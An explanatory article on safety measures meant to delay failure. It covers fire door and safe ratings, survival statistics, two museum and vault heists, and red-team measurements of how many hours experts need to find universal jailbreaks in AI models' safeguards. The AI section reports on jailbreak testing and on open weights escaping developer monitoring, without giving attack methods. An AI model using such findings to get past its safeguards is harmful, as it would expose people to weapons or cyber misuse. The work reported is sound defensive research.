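# Safety strategies that aim to delay failure rather than prevent it

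## What it means to aim for delay

A delay strategy is a safety measure meant to postpone a failure rather than prevent it. People use one when the extra time allows something useful to happen, such as occupants leaving a burning building or a laboratory finishing a vaccine. Manufacturers rate some safes by how many minutes they can resist a burglar. Some proposals to slow the development of the most capable AI systems rest on similar reasoning.

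Fire doors are a familiar example. To rate one, a laboratory installs it as a builder would, heats one side in a furnace and takes measurements from the other. The laboratory reports the door's "time to failure" in minutes, according to *Fire doors that stand the heat*, a guide from the New Zealand building research organisation BRANZ. The door's integrity fails when gaps, cracks, warping or a broken latch let flames through. Its insulation fails when too much heat comes through, and for the door leaf the limit is an average temperature rise of 140 kelvin. A door rated –/60/30 held back flames for 60 minutes and heat for 30.

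A fire door is meant to give people time to escape and the fire brigade time to attend, according to London Fire Brigade's *Fire doors*. It isn't expected to outlast a fire that no one fights. How long it should hold depends on what it separates. Under a London Fire Brigade guidance note, there should usually be at least 30 minutes of fire resistance along escape routes, and sometimes 60 or more between a basement and the rest of a building.

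Other safety measures remove the hazard. The *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency CDC, ranks ways of protecting workers and puts elimination first. One example of elimination is changing a process so that nobody has to use a toxic chemical. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed up this approach in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which Dennis Hendershot recounts in Chemical Engineering Progress (2012). A plant with no chlorine on site cannot have a chlorine leak, so its managers don't need to know how long a chlorine tank will hold.

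Hazards often cannot be eliminated. Hendershot gives the example of petrol, which is useful and dangerous because it burns. Kletz also accepted that safer processes would take time to develop and might often prove impossible. In practice the two approaches overlap. CDC tells employers to provide protective equipment while they are still developing other controls, so workers can use respirators until a hazardous chemical is eliminated.

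### Describing a time to failure

A fire door may not last for the number of minutes in its rating. After the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, the Metropolitan Police tested a glazed flat door of the kind used in the building. Investigators believed it was designed to resist fire for up to 30 minutes. Sajid Javid, then the minister responsible for housing, told Parliament that it failed after about 15 minutes (*Update on Grenfell Tower fire*, 2018).

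Nobody knows when a failure will happen, so statisticians describe the time to failure with probabilities. Their field, survival analysis, began with John Graunt's life table of 1662, according to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021). The field's tools work equally well for people, machines and safety measures.

The survival curve, S(t), gives the probability that a measure is still holding at time t. It starts at 1 and can only go down. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that the measure has held so far. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and may differ at the next. Suppose 1,000 identical doors face identical fires, 500 are still holding after an hour, and 50 of those fail in the next minute. The hazard rate is then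 about 10% per minute, because it counts only the 500 doors that were still holding, even though just 5% of the original doors failed in that minute.

Either quantity determines the other. In a short interval dt, a fraction h(t)dt of the surviving doors fails, so S falls by h(t)S(t)dt. Dividing by S(t) shows that the logarithm of S falls at the rate h(t). Adding up those falls from time 0, when S is 1, gives the formula that Germán Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, derives in the same way:

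S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(x) dx)

The integral is the cumulative hazard, which Rodríguez describes as the sum of the risks faced up to time t.

The expected time to failure is the average of the possible times to failure, weighted by their probabilities. It equals the area under the survival curve. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the curve is S(t) = exp(−ht) and the expected time to failure is 1/h.

That average is easy to misread. A safeguard with a constant 1% chance of failing each month has an expected time to failure of 1/0.01 = 100 months, or more than eight years. But its chance of surviving the first year is 0.99¹², or 88.6%, so it has about an 11% chance of failing in that time. Half of all such safeguards fail within 69 months, and about 63% fail before month 100, because a few very long-lived ones raise the average. About 95% have failed after 25 years, and that share keeps rising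 towards 100%.

Tim Adams, a NASA engineer, makes the same point about floods. In Adams (2017), *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, he takes land in a "100-year floodplain", where floods come once a century on average, and calculates a 9.5% chance of at least one flood in any ten-year period. (He gets 9.6% if he treats each year as a separate draw instead of letting the risk run continuously. The safeguard's one-year figure has the same small wobble, between 11.3% and 11.4%.)

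The average is less useful for planning than the length of time one can rely on the safeguard at a chosen level of confidence. If the hazard rate is constant, the probability of survival stays above p for ln(p)/ln(q) times as long as it stays above q. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses this rule to model how AI agents' success rates drop as tasks get longer. For the safeguard with the 100-month average, the rule gives 69 months at 50% confidence, 22 months at 80%, 10.5 months at 90%, and about one month at 99%.

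A constant hazard rate is the simplest assumption, but many manufactured products follow a bathtub curve. NIST describes a failure rate that starts high and falls quickly as defective units drop out, stays flat for a long stretch, and then rises as parts wear out. A fire door in a furnace is unlikely to fail in its first minute and much more likely to fail in its sixtieth. The hazard can also rise because of something outside the safety measure. For example, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list the possibility that some AI safety techniques work only up to a certain level of AI capability.

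How the hazard rate changes over time matters even when the average life stays the same. One of NIST's examples is a fuel pump with a rising hazard rate, in a car that runs 800 hours a year. The pump's expected time to failure works out at about 7,200 hours, or nine years. About 3% of these pumps fail in the first year and 30% within five. If the hazard rate were constant and the average life the same, about 10% would fail in the first year and 43% within five. So for someone who needs only a short delay, a measure that wears out can be a better choice than one that fails at random, even if the two last equally long on average.

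### When a delay becomes prevention

A 60-minute fire door is built to delay a fire. If firefighters put out the fire in minute 20, the door's hazard rate drops to zero and it never fails. In that case, the door has prevented the fire from spreading.

The same is possible when the danger shrinks gradually. Under a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, failure is certain in the long run because the cumulative hazard grows without limit. If the rate instead starts at 10% a year and halves smoothly every year, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 0.10/ln 2, or about 0.144, and the chance of never failing is exp(−0.144), or about 87%.

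The exact figure depends on how the risk halves. David Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, uses yearly steps. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and the risk halves at the start of each new year, the total risk over an infinite future equals that of two years at the starting level, so the chance of lasting forever is 0.9², or 81%.

The hazard rate has to fall fast enough, not just fall. The table compares the two rates above with a third that starts at 10% a year and falls more slowly. This third rate is 10% divided by one plus the number of years, so it is 5% after one year, 3.3% after two and 1% after nine.

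| Chance of still holding after | Constant 10% a year | Slow fall from 10% | Halving every year from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| 5 years | 61% | 84% | 87% |
| 10 years | 37% | 79% | 87% |
| 50 years | 0.7% | 67% | 87% |
| Forever | 0% | 0% | 87% |

With the slow fall, failure is still mathematically certain, because the cumulative hazard grows without limit. But the measure has even odds of lasting 1,023 years, which for nearly any practical purpose is as good as the result in the right-hand column. That it will fail eventually is therefore a weak objection to a measure like this.

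Eubanks also warns that any fixed yearly chance of destruction, however small, makes surviving forever impossible, whatever happens to the other risks. Adding a constant 0.1% a year to the halving example lowers the chance of lasting a century from 87% to 78%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years to 32%. Permanent safety therefore requires removing that last 0.1%, but someone who needs only fifty years can probably accept it.

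A measure that might never fail has no usable expected time to failure. Rodríguez compares this to the average age at marriage, which nobody can calculate for a whole population because some people never marry. One can still calculate an average for the cases that end in failure. In the halving example, 13% of cases fail, after 1.4 years on average. Nearly all the danger comes early, before the improvements have had much effect.

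The hazard rate usually falls only if someone uses the delay to fight the fire, repair the weakness or find a substitute for the dangerous material. The formula does not show this cause. If nobody does the work, the left-hand column of the table applies.

### Whether the delay is long enough

To work, a delay strategy must hold off failure for longer than detection, response, repair or preparation takes. Fire engineers apply this as a formal rule by comparing the time people need to escape (the required time) with the time until conditions in the building become untenable (the available time) (Purser, 2003, *ASET And RSET*). Australia's building code requires designers in certain scenarios to show that the available time is greater than the required time (ABCB, 2019, *NCC 2019 Volume Two*).

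The time to failure and the time needed are both uncertain, so an expected time to failure that barely exceeds the time needed gives little assurance. MBIE's *Safety margin in fire safety design*, guidance from New Zealand's building ministry, calls for a safety margin because input data are limited and the methods of analysis simplify what happens in a real fire. The margin may have to be large. The safeguard with the 1% monthly chance of failure has an 89% chance of holding until a permanent repair is finished if the repair takes 12 months. That chance falls to 70% if the repair overruns to 36 months, and to 37% if it takes 100 months, which is the safeguard's expected time to failure. Under a constant hazard rate, a 90% chance of lasting long enough requires an expected time to failure about nine and a half times the time needed.

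The value of a delay also depends on what people do in the meantime, whether they can renew the delay, and whether the eventual failure becomes worse.

The remaining response time starts to fall only once someone begins responding. A 60-minute fire door gives very little protection to a sleeping household with no smoke alarm, because the hour passes before anyone acts. A ten-minute delay could help more if the fire brigade is already on its way.

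Renewal can turn short delays into a long one. Eubanks imagines data on a hard drive that has only a 50% chance of surviving any given year. Left alone, the data are certain to be lost eventually. If the owner instead replaces failed drives and adds one more each year, the data are on one drive in the first year, two in the second and three in the third. The chance of getting through each year is then 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on, and the chance of keeping the data forever is about 29%. This calculation assumes that the drives fail independently, but a single fire can destroy every copy if they are all in one building. Some delays cannot be renewed, such as the hour a door holds back a fire before burning through.

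Delay can also make failure more damaging. A fire in a closed room may run short of oxygen and fill the room with hot, unburnt gas, which can ignite explosively when somebody opens the door. This added damage can outweigh the benefit of a lower chance of failure. If a delay halves the chance of an eventual failure, from 40% to 20%, but triples the damage that failure would do, the expected damage rises by half, from 0.4 to 0.6 times the damage of an immediate failure.

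## Safes rated in minutes of resistance

A burglar with enough time and the right tools can get into any safe. Safes differ in how long that takes, what equipment it requires and how much evidence it leaves, as the computer scientist Matt Blaze explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004). The safe industry has measured these delays for decades, and Blaze found nothing as exact in computer security.

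### How a safe earns its rating in the United States

American safes usually get their ratings from UL, a testing organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, under the standard UL 687. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) lists ten classes, and the table shows all but the one for deposit safes, which has no time in its name.

| Class | Means of attack | Minutes | Where testers attack |
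| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL-15 | Tools | 15 | Door and front face |
| TL-30 | Tools | 30 | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and torches | 30 | Door and front face |
| TL-15X6 | Tools | 15 | Door and body |
| TL-30X6 | Tools | 30 | Door and body |
| TRTL-15X6 | Tools and torches | 15 | Door and body |
| TRTL-30X6 | Tools and torches | 30 | Door and body |
| TRTL-60X6 | Tools and torches | 60 | Door and body |
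| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torches and explosives | 60 | Door and body |

Even the strongest safes are rated for only an hour. Gun safes have a separate standard, UL 1037. At its lowest level, one technician attacks the safe for five minutes with common hand tools, according to UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*.

For a TL-15 rating, two testers attack the safe with hammers of up to 8 pounds, pry bars of up to 5 feet and drills of up to half an inch, among other tools. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. A round hole of that size is just over 2¾ inches across, and most people would struggle to get a hand through it, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. For a TL-30 rating, testers can also use abrasive cutting wheels and power saws.

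The testers know far more about the safe than most burglars would. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, they study the blueprints for weak points beforehand and can take a sample apart to see how it works.

The minutes in a rating are net working time. According to Safe and Vault Store, "when the tool comes off the safe, the clock stops". Testers can rest, change a drill bit or discuss what to try next while the clock is stopped, so a 30-minute test may take hours.

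Stopping the clock when the attackers pause makes the test harder for the safe to pass. How often burglars pause depends on their stamina and planning, and a manufacturer shouldn't get credit for that. Leaving the pauses out also makes it easier to compare safes that different people attacked.

Real break-ins therefore tend to take longer than the rated time. JCK's *How Safe Is Your Safe?*, a jewellery trade magazine article from around 2000, cites security experts who say a typical burglar could need as much as three or four times as long. Blaze notes that some US government containers are rated at zero minutes against forced entry, yet opening one in the field may take an hour or more.

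The UL rating, which JCK describes as the minimum protection that a safe provides, holds only for the tools used in the test. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, complains in *Physical Protection* (2008) that certifiers often place unrealistic limits on the attacker's tools. He says a typical bank vault is certified to resist attack for ten minutes, but a fire department can enter it in two minutes with an abrasive wheel. Blaze treats ratings as guidelines for comparing safes, because someone may invent a better tool after the test.

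UL has tried to keep up with burglars by reviewing certified products every seven years. Steve Schmit, who ran its safe-testing programme at the time of the JCK article, said older products had to be "re-proofed" because burglars were getting better tools. The US Defense Department's *UFC 4-026-01* (2020), a set of rules for designing buildings to resist forced entry, similarly advises designers to revisit their plans when the level of risk changes.

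### The European points system

The European standard, EN 1143-1, grades safes in resistance units instead of minutes. The units combine working time with a weight for each tool. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reproduces the 2012 edition, gives this formula for the score from one attack:

V = (Σt × c) + ΣBV

Σt is the total working time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient among the tools used, and ΣBV is the sum of the tools' basic values. The coefficient reflects noise, smoke, fumes and anything else that makes someone more likely to notice the attack. It ranges from 5 units a minute for small hand tools to 15 for the heaviest tools that testers may use on a safe. The basic value, added once for each tool, reflects how hard the tool is to obtain, carry and use. A small screwdriver adds nothing, while a large electric hammer adds 25 units.

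Suppose testers make a hole in a safe by using a large electric hammer for eight minutes and a long crowbar for four. The hammer has a coefficient of 10 and the crowbar 7.5, but the formula applies the higher coefficient to all 12 minutes. The basic values are 25 for the hammer, 4 for its chisel and 7 for the crowbar, or 36 in total. The score is (12 × 10) + 36 = 156 units.

Grade IV requires 120 units for a hole of this kind and grade V requires 180, so the safe's score is high enough for grade IV. The hole must be about 12.5 cm across, roughly three times the area of the hole in the UL test. To earn the grade, the safe must also score 180 units against complete entry, which means an opening about 35 cm across or a door open wide enough to count.

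If the testers could have made the same hole in 12 minutes with the crowbar alone, the score would be (12 × 7.5) + 7 = 97 units, which is only enough for grade III. Both safes held for 12 minutes, but the first scores higher because a burglar would have to bring more equipment and make more noise.

A European grade does not translate directly into minutes, because the units also depend on the tools used. Grade V requires 270 units against complete entry, which could be up to 54 minutes of work with small hand tools but no more than 18 with the heaviest ones. A security company whose guards take 20 minutes to arrive would need to know which time applies. The extra weight for noisy tools also makes sense only if someone is close enough to hear them.

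European tests time attacks in much the same way as American ones. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. Time spent freeing a stuck drill bit counts, but time spent clearing debris or inspecting the damage does not. For heavy two-handed hammers, testers calculate the time from the number of blows, with a limit of 250 per attack. The team must choose the tools and plan of attack that it thinks will give the lowest score.

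The standard also requires any safe of grade III or above to have a cable hole, or some other preparation for connecting it to an alarm system.

### Why a rating means little without an alarm

If nobody detects a break-in, a 30-minute safe only delays the burglar by 30 minutes. Anderson argues that one can judge a barrier only by also considering the threat and the available detection and response. He points out that burglars who can work undisturbed all weekend will get through even eight inches of concrete.

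Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, expressed this as an inequality in *Time-Based Security Explained* (1998), which he wrote about computer networks:

P > D + R

P is the protection time, D is the time until someone detects the attack, and R is the time they then take to react. This resembles the fire engineers' comparison of available and required time. If there is no protection, P is zero and the intruder has unrestricted access to the system for D + R.

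Designers of physical security use a closely related rule that only delay after detection counts. Mary Lynn Garcia of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, teaches it in her textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001). Subtracting D from both sides of Schwartau's inequality gives the rule as P − D > R, where P − D is the delay that remains once the alarm has sounded.

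Suppose a burglar needs exactly 30 minutes to open a shop's safe, and the guards arrive 20 minutes after an alarm. The burglar starts at minute 0 and leaves as soon as the safe is open.

| What raises the alarm | Alarm sounds | Guards arrive | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sensor on the door of the room | Minute 0 | Minute 20 | 10 minutes to spare |
| A vibration sensor on the safe | Minute 8 | Minute 28 | 2 minutes to spare |
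| A neighbour who hears drilling | Minute 15 | Minute 35 | 5 minutes late |
| A switch that trips when the safe opens | Minute 30 | Minute 50 | 20 minutes late |

If the guards take 20 minutes to arrive, the alarm on a 30-minute safe has to sound before minute 10. With a 60-minute safe it could sound as late as minute 40, so the neighbour's call would be early enough. The switch would still be useless because it trips only when the safe opens. The guards would arrive 20 minutes too late however long the safe held. JCK priced one maker's TL-15 and TL-30 safes at $2,000 to $10,000 and its TRTL-30X6 safes at $30,000. An owner who relies on such a switch should probably buy a better sensor before a stronger safe.

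Some attacks may never trigger an alarm. Blaze describes how to work out the combination of many common mechanical locks by feeling for tiny irregularities through the dial. This usually takes 30 to 60 minutes and leaves little or no evidence, and a burglar can spread it over several visits if nobody watches the place.

US government ratings for filing cabinets that hold classified papers seem to allow for this. A guide from the Naval Facilities Engineering Service Center gives three figures for a Class 5 cabinet. It should resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes and covert entry, which an expert could detect afterwards, for 30. For surreptitious entry, which even an expert inspection would miss, the figure is 20 man-hours, or 120 times as long as for forced entry. A long delay makes sense there, since an intruder who leaves no trace gives nobody a reason to respond. (A man-minute is one person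 working for one minute, so two people working together could use up the 10 in five minutes.)

### Hatton Garden and the Louvre

Over the Easter weekend of 2015, a gang broke into the vault of a safe deposit company in Hatton Garden, London's jewellery district. They climbed down a lift shaft and drilled through about half a metre of concrete. The alarm went off, and according to the Metropolitan Police, the monitoring company called them at 12:21 a.m. on Friday 3 April, but the call received a grade that meant no officers would attend. The force later admitted that its staff had not followed normal procedures. A security guard went to the building, saw no sign of a break-in from outside and left.

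A heavy cabinet of deposit boxes stood behind the hole, and the gang's hydraulic equipment failed before they could push it over. They left on Friday morning, returned on Saturday night with a replacement, and emptied dozens of boxes. Prosecutors put the loss at up to £14 million. Staff found the damage on Tuesday.

The boxes stayed out of reach for nearly two days after the alarm. The police had all of that time to respond, although most of it would not count as net working time because the gang had gone home. In Schwartau's terms, protection time (P) was far longer than detection time (D), but the plan failed because there was no effective response (R). A thicker wall would probably have made no difference unless it had stopped the gang altogether. Anderson warns that one way to defeat an alarm is to persuade its operators that it has become unreliable. In Hatton Garden, people treated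 a real alarm much like a false one.

The margin was far smaller at the Louvre on 19 October 2025. Thieves parked a truck with a furniture lift outside at about 9:30 a.m. They broke through a first-floor window at 9:34 and left the gallery at 9:38 with jewels worth an estimated €88 million.

The French culture ministry ordered an inquiry, and Noël Corbin, the head of its inspectorate, presented the findings to senators that December. He said guards or police could have prevented the escape if they had been about 30 seconds quicker. Only one of two cameras near the break-in was working, and the control room had too few screens for staff to watch its footage live. Police also went to the wrong place first because of poor coordination.

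According to the inquiry's timeline, the thieves needed about eight minutes from parking the truck to leaving the gallery, so P was about 8. If detection came with the break-in at 9:34, D was 4. Responders arrived half a minute too late, so R was about 4.5 and D + R was about 8.5. If a guard had noticed the lift on camera at 9:31 and the response had taken just as long, help would have arrived at around 9:35:30, while the thieves were still inside.

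A stronger barrier could also have delayed the thieves for the missing half minute. Laurence des Cars, the museum's director at the time, told senators that the display cases dated from 2019 and that their designers had planned for an attack with weapons from inside the museum. The thieves instead used disc cutters. But at Hatton Garden, even another hour of protection would not have helped.

### What may not carry over to software

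People in computer security have long wanted ratings like these. The "Cyber UL" paper on Packet Storm, an online security archive, proposed rating computer security products by the time and tools needed to defeat them, as UL does with safes. Some researchers now report how many hours it takes to get past the safeguards on AI models. But safe ratings depend on conditions that software may not meet.

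A rating in minutes assumes a known set of tools. Under EN 1143-1, testers may not pick the lock or manipulate it without damage during the tool attack, because locks have their own standard. In 2025 the researchers Mark Omo and James Rowley described ways to open safes that have Securam Prologic electronic locks. One method exploits a feature meant for locksmiths, and Omo said he could get the code with "no specialized hardware", as quoted by Schneier (2025) in *Hacking Electronic Safes*. The time needed to cut through the steel may not matter for a safe with such a lock.

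Software attackers regularly find methods that others can reuse. A burglar who takes 25 minutes to cut open one safe will need about as long for the next identical one, but someone who spends 25 hours finding a flaw in a program can publish it, and the next attacker may need only seconds. The time the first attacker took is therefore a poor guide to how long the second will take. Blaze saw this as a major difference between physical and software security, since few physical weaknesses allow an attack that is cheap, low-risk and easy to repeat.

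A burglar also has to be present, which makes noise and long drilling risky. EN 1143-1 requires free-standing safes weighing less than a tonne to have at least one anchoring hole, which makes it harder to carry one off and open it somewhere quiet. A remote attacker can work from another country and try many approaches at once. An attacker who has a copy of the software can also work offline, where the developer can't detect the attack. This is true of an AI model whose developer has released its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. D then has no limit, so no finite P is long enough.

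Responding to an attack is easier with software than with safes, at least when the software runs on a company's own servers, because the company can block an account within seconds and repair the flaw for every user at once. It still needs staff to read the alerts and act on them before the attacker gets what they came for. Although police can sometimes recover stolen jewels, nobody can reliably retrieve every copy of stolen data.

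## AI safeguards rated by the hours needed to defeat them

Companies that run AI models try to stop people from using them to make weapons or break into computers. They train the models to refuse such requests, and some add separate programs that screen conversations. Testers have begun to rate these safeguards by the hours of work needed to get past them. The idea of rating computer systems this way is more than thirty years old.

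### Effort instead of time

In the early 1990s, the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" graded computer systems by the safeguards in their design. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that a system with a higher grade might not resist attack any better in practice. They wanted a measure like the ones reliability engineers use, such as how long a machine runs before it fails.

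Elapsed time is a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks can go without a breach indefinitely. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which would include money, skill and experience as well as hours. It would also include time spent practising on a different computer and the size of any bribe, even though a bribe takes little time to offer.

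With effort in place of time, the survival curve becomes what they called the security function:

R(e) = P(E > e)

E is the effort the next breach will take, and R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. The hazard rate is therefore measured per unit of effort.

Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons for this hazard rate to fall or rise. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so each further hour should achieve less. But they also learn from their failures, which should make later hours more productive. If the two effects roughly cancel, the hazard rate is constant and the exponential curve applies. The researchers also doubted that R(e) always falls to zero, since some systems might withstand any amount of effort.

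To estimate how many months a system will last, its owner also needs to know how much effort attackers spend each month. That effort depends on how attractive the target is and can change without any change to the system.

### Students attack a university network

Littlewood and colleagues suggested gathering data by having "tame" attackers attack a real system. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues reported a pilot experiment of this kind, the first they knew of, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg.

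The target was a set of 22 Sun workstations with a shared file server, which other people kept using as normal. The researchers planted no weaknesses in it. They wanted 10 to 15 attackers and chose final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time, partly because they feared that less keen students would achieve no breaches. Each attacker had an ordinary user account and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The usual administrator continued his fairly light monitoring. A separate experimenter enforced the rules and recorded what happened, and the students reported their own actions and motives.

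Nobody knew how to combine skill, money and hours into a single number. Olovsson and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by picking attackers with similar expertise, so that differences in hours would roughly reflect differences in effort.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) drew on the Chalmers experiments to hypothesize, in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, that an attack has three phases. Breaches are rare during the learning phase, and in a companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), the two researchers attribute any that do occur to luck. Success becomes much more likely in the standard attack phase, then less likely again in the innovative phase, presumably because the attackers have used up the known methods and must invent new ones.

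In the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, which means a constant hazard rate. A student who had gone five hours without a breach was no more likely to achieve one in the next hour than a student who had just succeeded. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that engineers' existing methods for predicting component failures might also work for security.

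That conclusion covers only the middle phase, and it concerns repeated breaches of an ordinary university network. The owner of a well-defended system cares most about the first breach, whose timing also depends on how long attackers take to learn. A system may survive a short test only because its attackers were still learning.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, now reports how long it takes to defeat the safeguards on AI models. Its specialists pose as malicious users, with the cooperation of the companies whose models they attack. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests its developer wants it to refuse. To count, the method must reliably produce forbidden information nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Xander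 Davies, whose team does this work, said in a talk that a single toxic reply matters less to his team than a method that works repeatedly, because a harmful project takes many exchanges with the model (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

The best-known result comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second. The two jailbreaks had similar success rates, 98% and 89%.

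The 40-fold rise is partly due to the tester using an already public weakness on the first model but having to develop a new method for the second. The 10 minutes therefore leave out whatever time the weakness's discoverer had spent. The second model was still much better defended, since a tester would hardly spend seven hours developing a method if a public one worked. But these figures don't show how long the first model would have held if no one had published its weakness.

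Davies himself calls the time needed "a pretty rough metric". Two figures for two models also don't show how much the time varies between experts. The success rates measure how often the model complied, not how much its answers would help a novice. However, the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

The testers had help that most attackers lack. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. Testers at UL similarly study a safe's blueprints before they attack it. Without this help, an outsider would probably need longer than the institute's testers did, though an insider might know just as much as they did.

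Progress has been uneven. Three comparisons, all from 2025, show how far the time can differ between targets.

| What differs | Weaker case | Stronger case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company that made the model | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The type of request, for one model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes (open weights) | 5 hours (closed) |

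The AI Security Institute attributes the gap between companies mostly to how much each one spends on defences and which of its models get the best ones. Some monitors look for only one type of misuse. Developers also find it easier to block subjects with few legitimate uses, because doing so inconveniences fewer honest customers. Even within one type of misuse, models answered some forbidden requests without a jailbreak, so the time needed was zero.

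The third row compares closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's monitors.

In a public competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI, a model's capability, as measured by a standard science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment. If he is right, the hours needed to defeat safeguards will not rise just because models improve, and they could fall at a company that cuts its spending on safeguards.

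The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. In 2026, its experts took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for testing, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It also worked when the model was carrying out longer tasks as an agent (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). For the later GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which describes OpenAI's own safety document.

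Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes it took in 2025 to defeat one model's safeguards on less defended subjects. Strong safeguards may therefore have spread from biology to cyber security, but the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different models and tests.

### Anthropic's public trials

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run larger trials in which outside attackers tested its constitutional classifiers. These are separate AI models that screen what users send to Claude and what it sends back. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The list permits recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas.

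In the first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single method. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

Anthropic then made the classifiers more practical. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the new version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while adding about 24% to computing costs. From 3 to 10 February 2025, the company invited the public to try to make a model protected by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total.

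No one defeated the system in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh, four entrants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

If every hour carried the same chance of success, a system that took less than 1,000 hours to defeat on average would have had under a 5% chance of lasting the first trial's 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. But participants averaged only about 16 hours each in that trial, and about 11 in the public test. If attackers first go through a learning phase, as the Chalmers students seemed to, many of these people may have stopped before it ended. An hour of their work probably tests a system much less than an hour from someone who attacks AI models for a living.

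*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's system in further trials. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight. The hours in the table are averages where there was more than one discovery.

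| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Hours to discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 (universal) |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 (universal) |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 (high-risk) |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 (high-risk) |

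The version for everyday use went an estimated 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. However, it faced only 198,000 attempts, far fewer than the previous generation did. At the older system's rate of failure, that many attempts would have produced 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 32% chance of none. They would also have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of one or none. So the new version is probably stronger, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is by itself weak evidence of that. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers changed the questions and the rewards between trials.

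### Equal averages, different delays

Safeguards with the same expected time to failure can differ greatly in usefulness.

Suppose one system will fail at year 10, and another has an even chance of failing at once or at year 20. Both have an expected time to failure of 10 years. If a permanent fix arrives in year 5, the first system is certain to last until then, but the second has only a 50% chance. The table adds a third system with the same average and a constant hazard rate, and shows what happens if the fix comes late.

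| System | Expected time to failure | Holds until year 5 | Holds until year 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails at year 10 | 10 years | 100% | 0% |
| Fails at once or at year 20 | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Constant hazard rate | 10 years | 61% | 22% |

The ranking depends on when the fix arrives. The first system is the best choice if the fix takes five years and the worst if it takes fifteen, so an owner who knows only that the average is ten years cannot choose among the systems.

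These systems also differ in what their owners can learn from a short test. If the second system is still holding after a day, its owner knows it will last 20 years, but a day's testing of the first gives no information about year 10. An early trial is therefore particularly valuable for a safeguard that might have an obvious flaw.

The same problem affects ratings in hours. If experts take seven hours on average to defeat a safeguard and the hazard rate is constant, 10% of them will succeed within 44 minutes and 25% within two hours. If every expert takes almost exactly seven hours, nobody will succeed that soon. A developer who needs two hours to notice and stop an attack would be fairly safe only in the second case.

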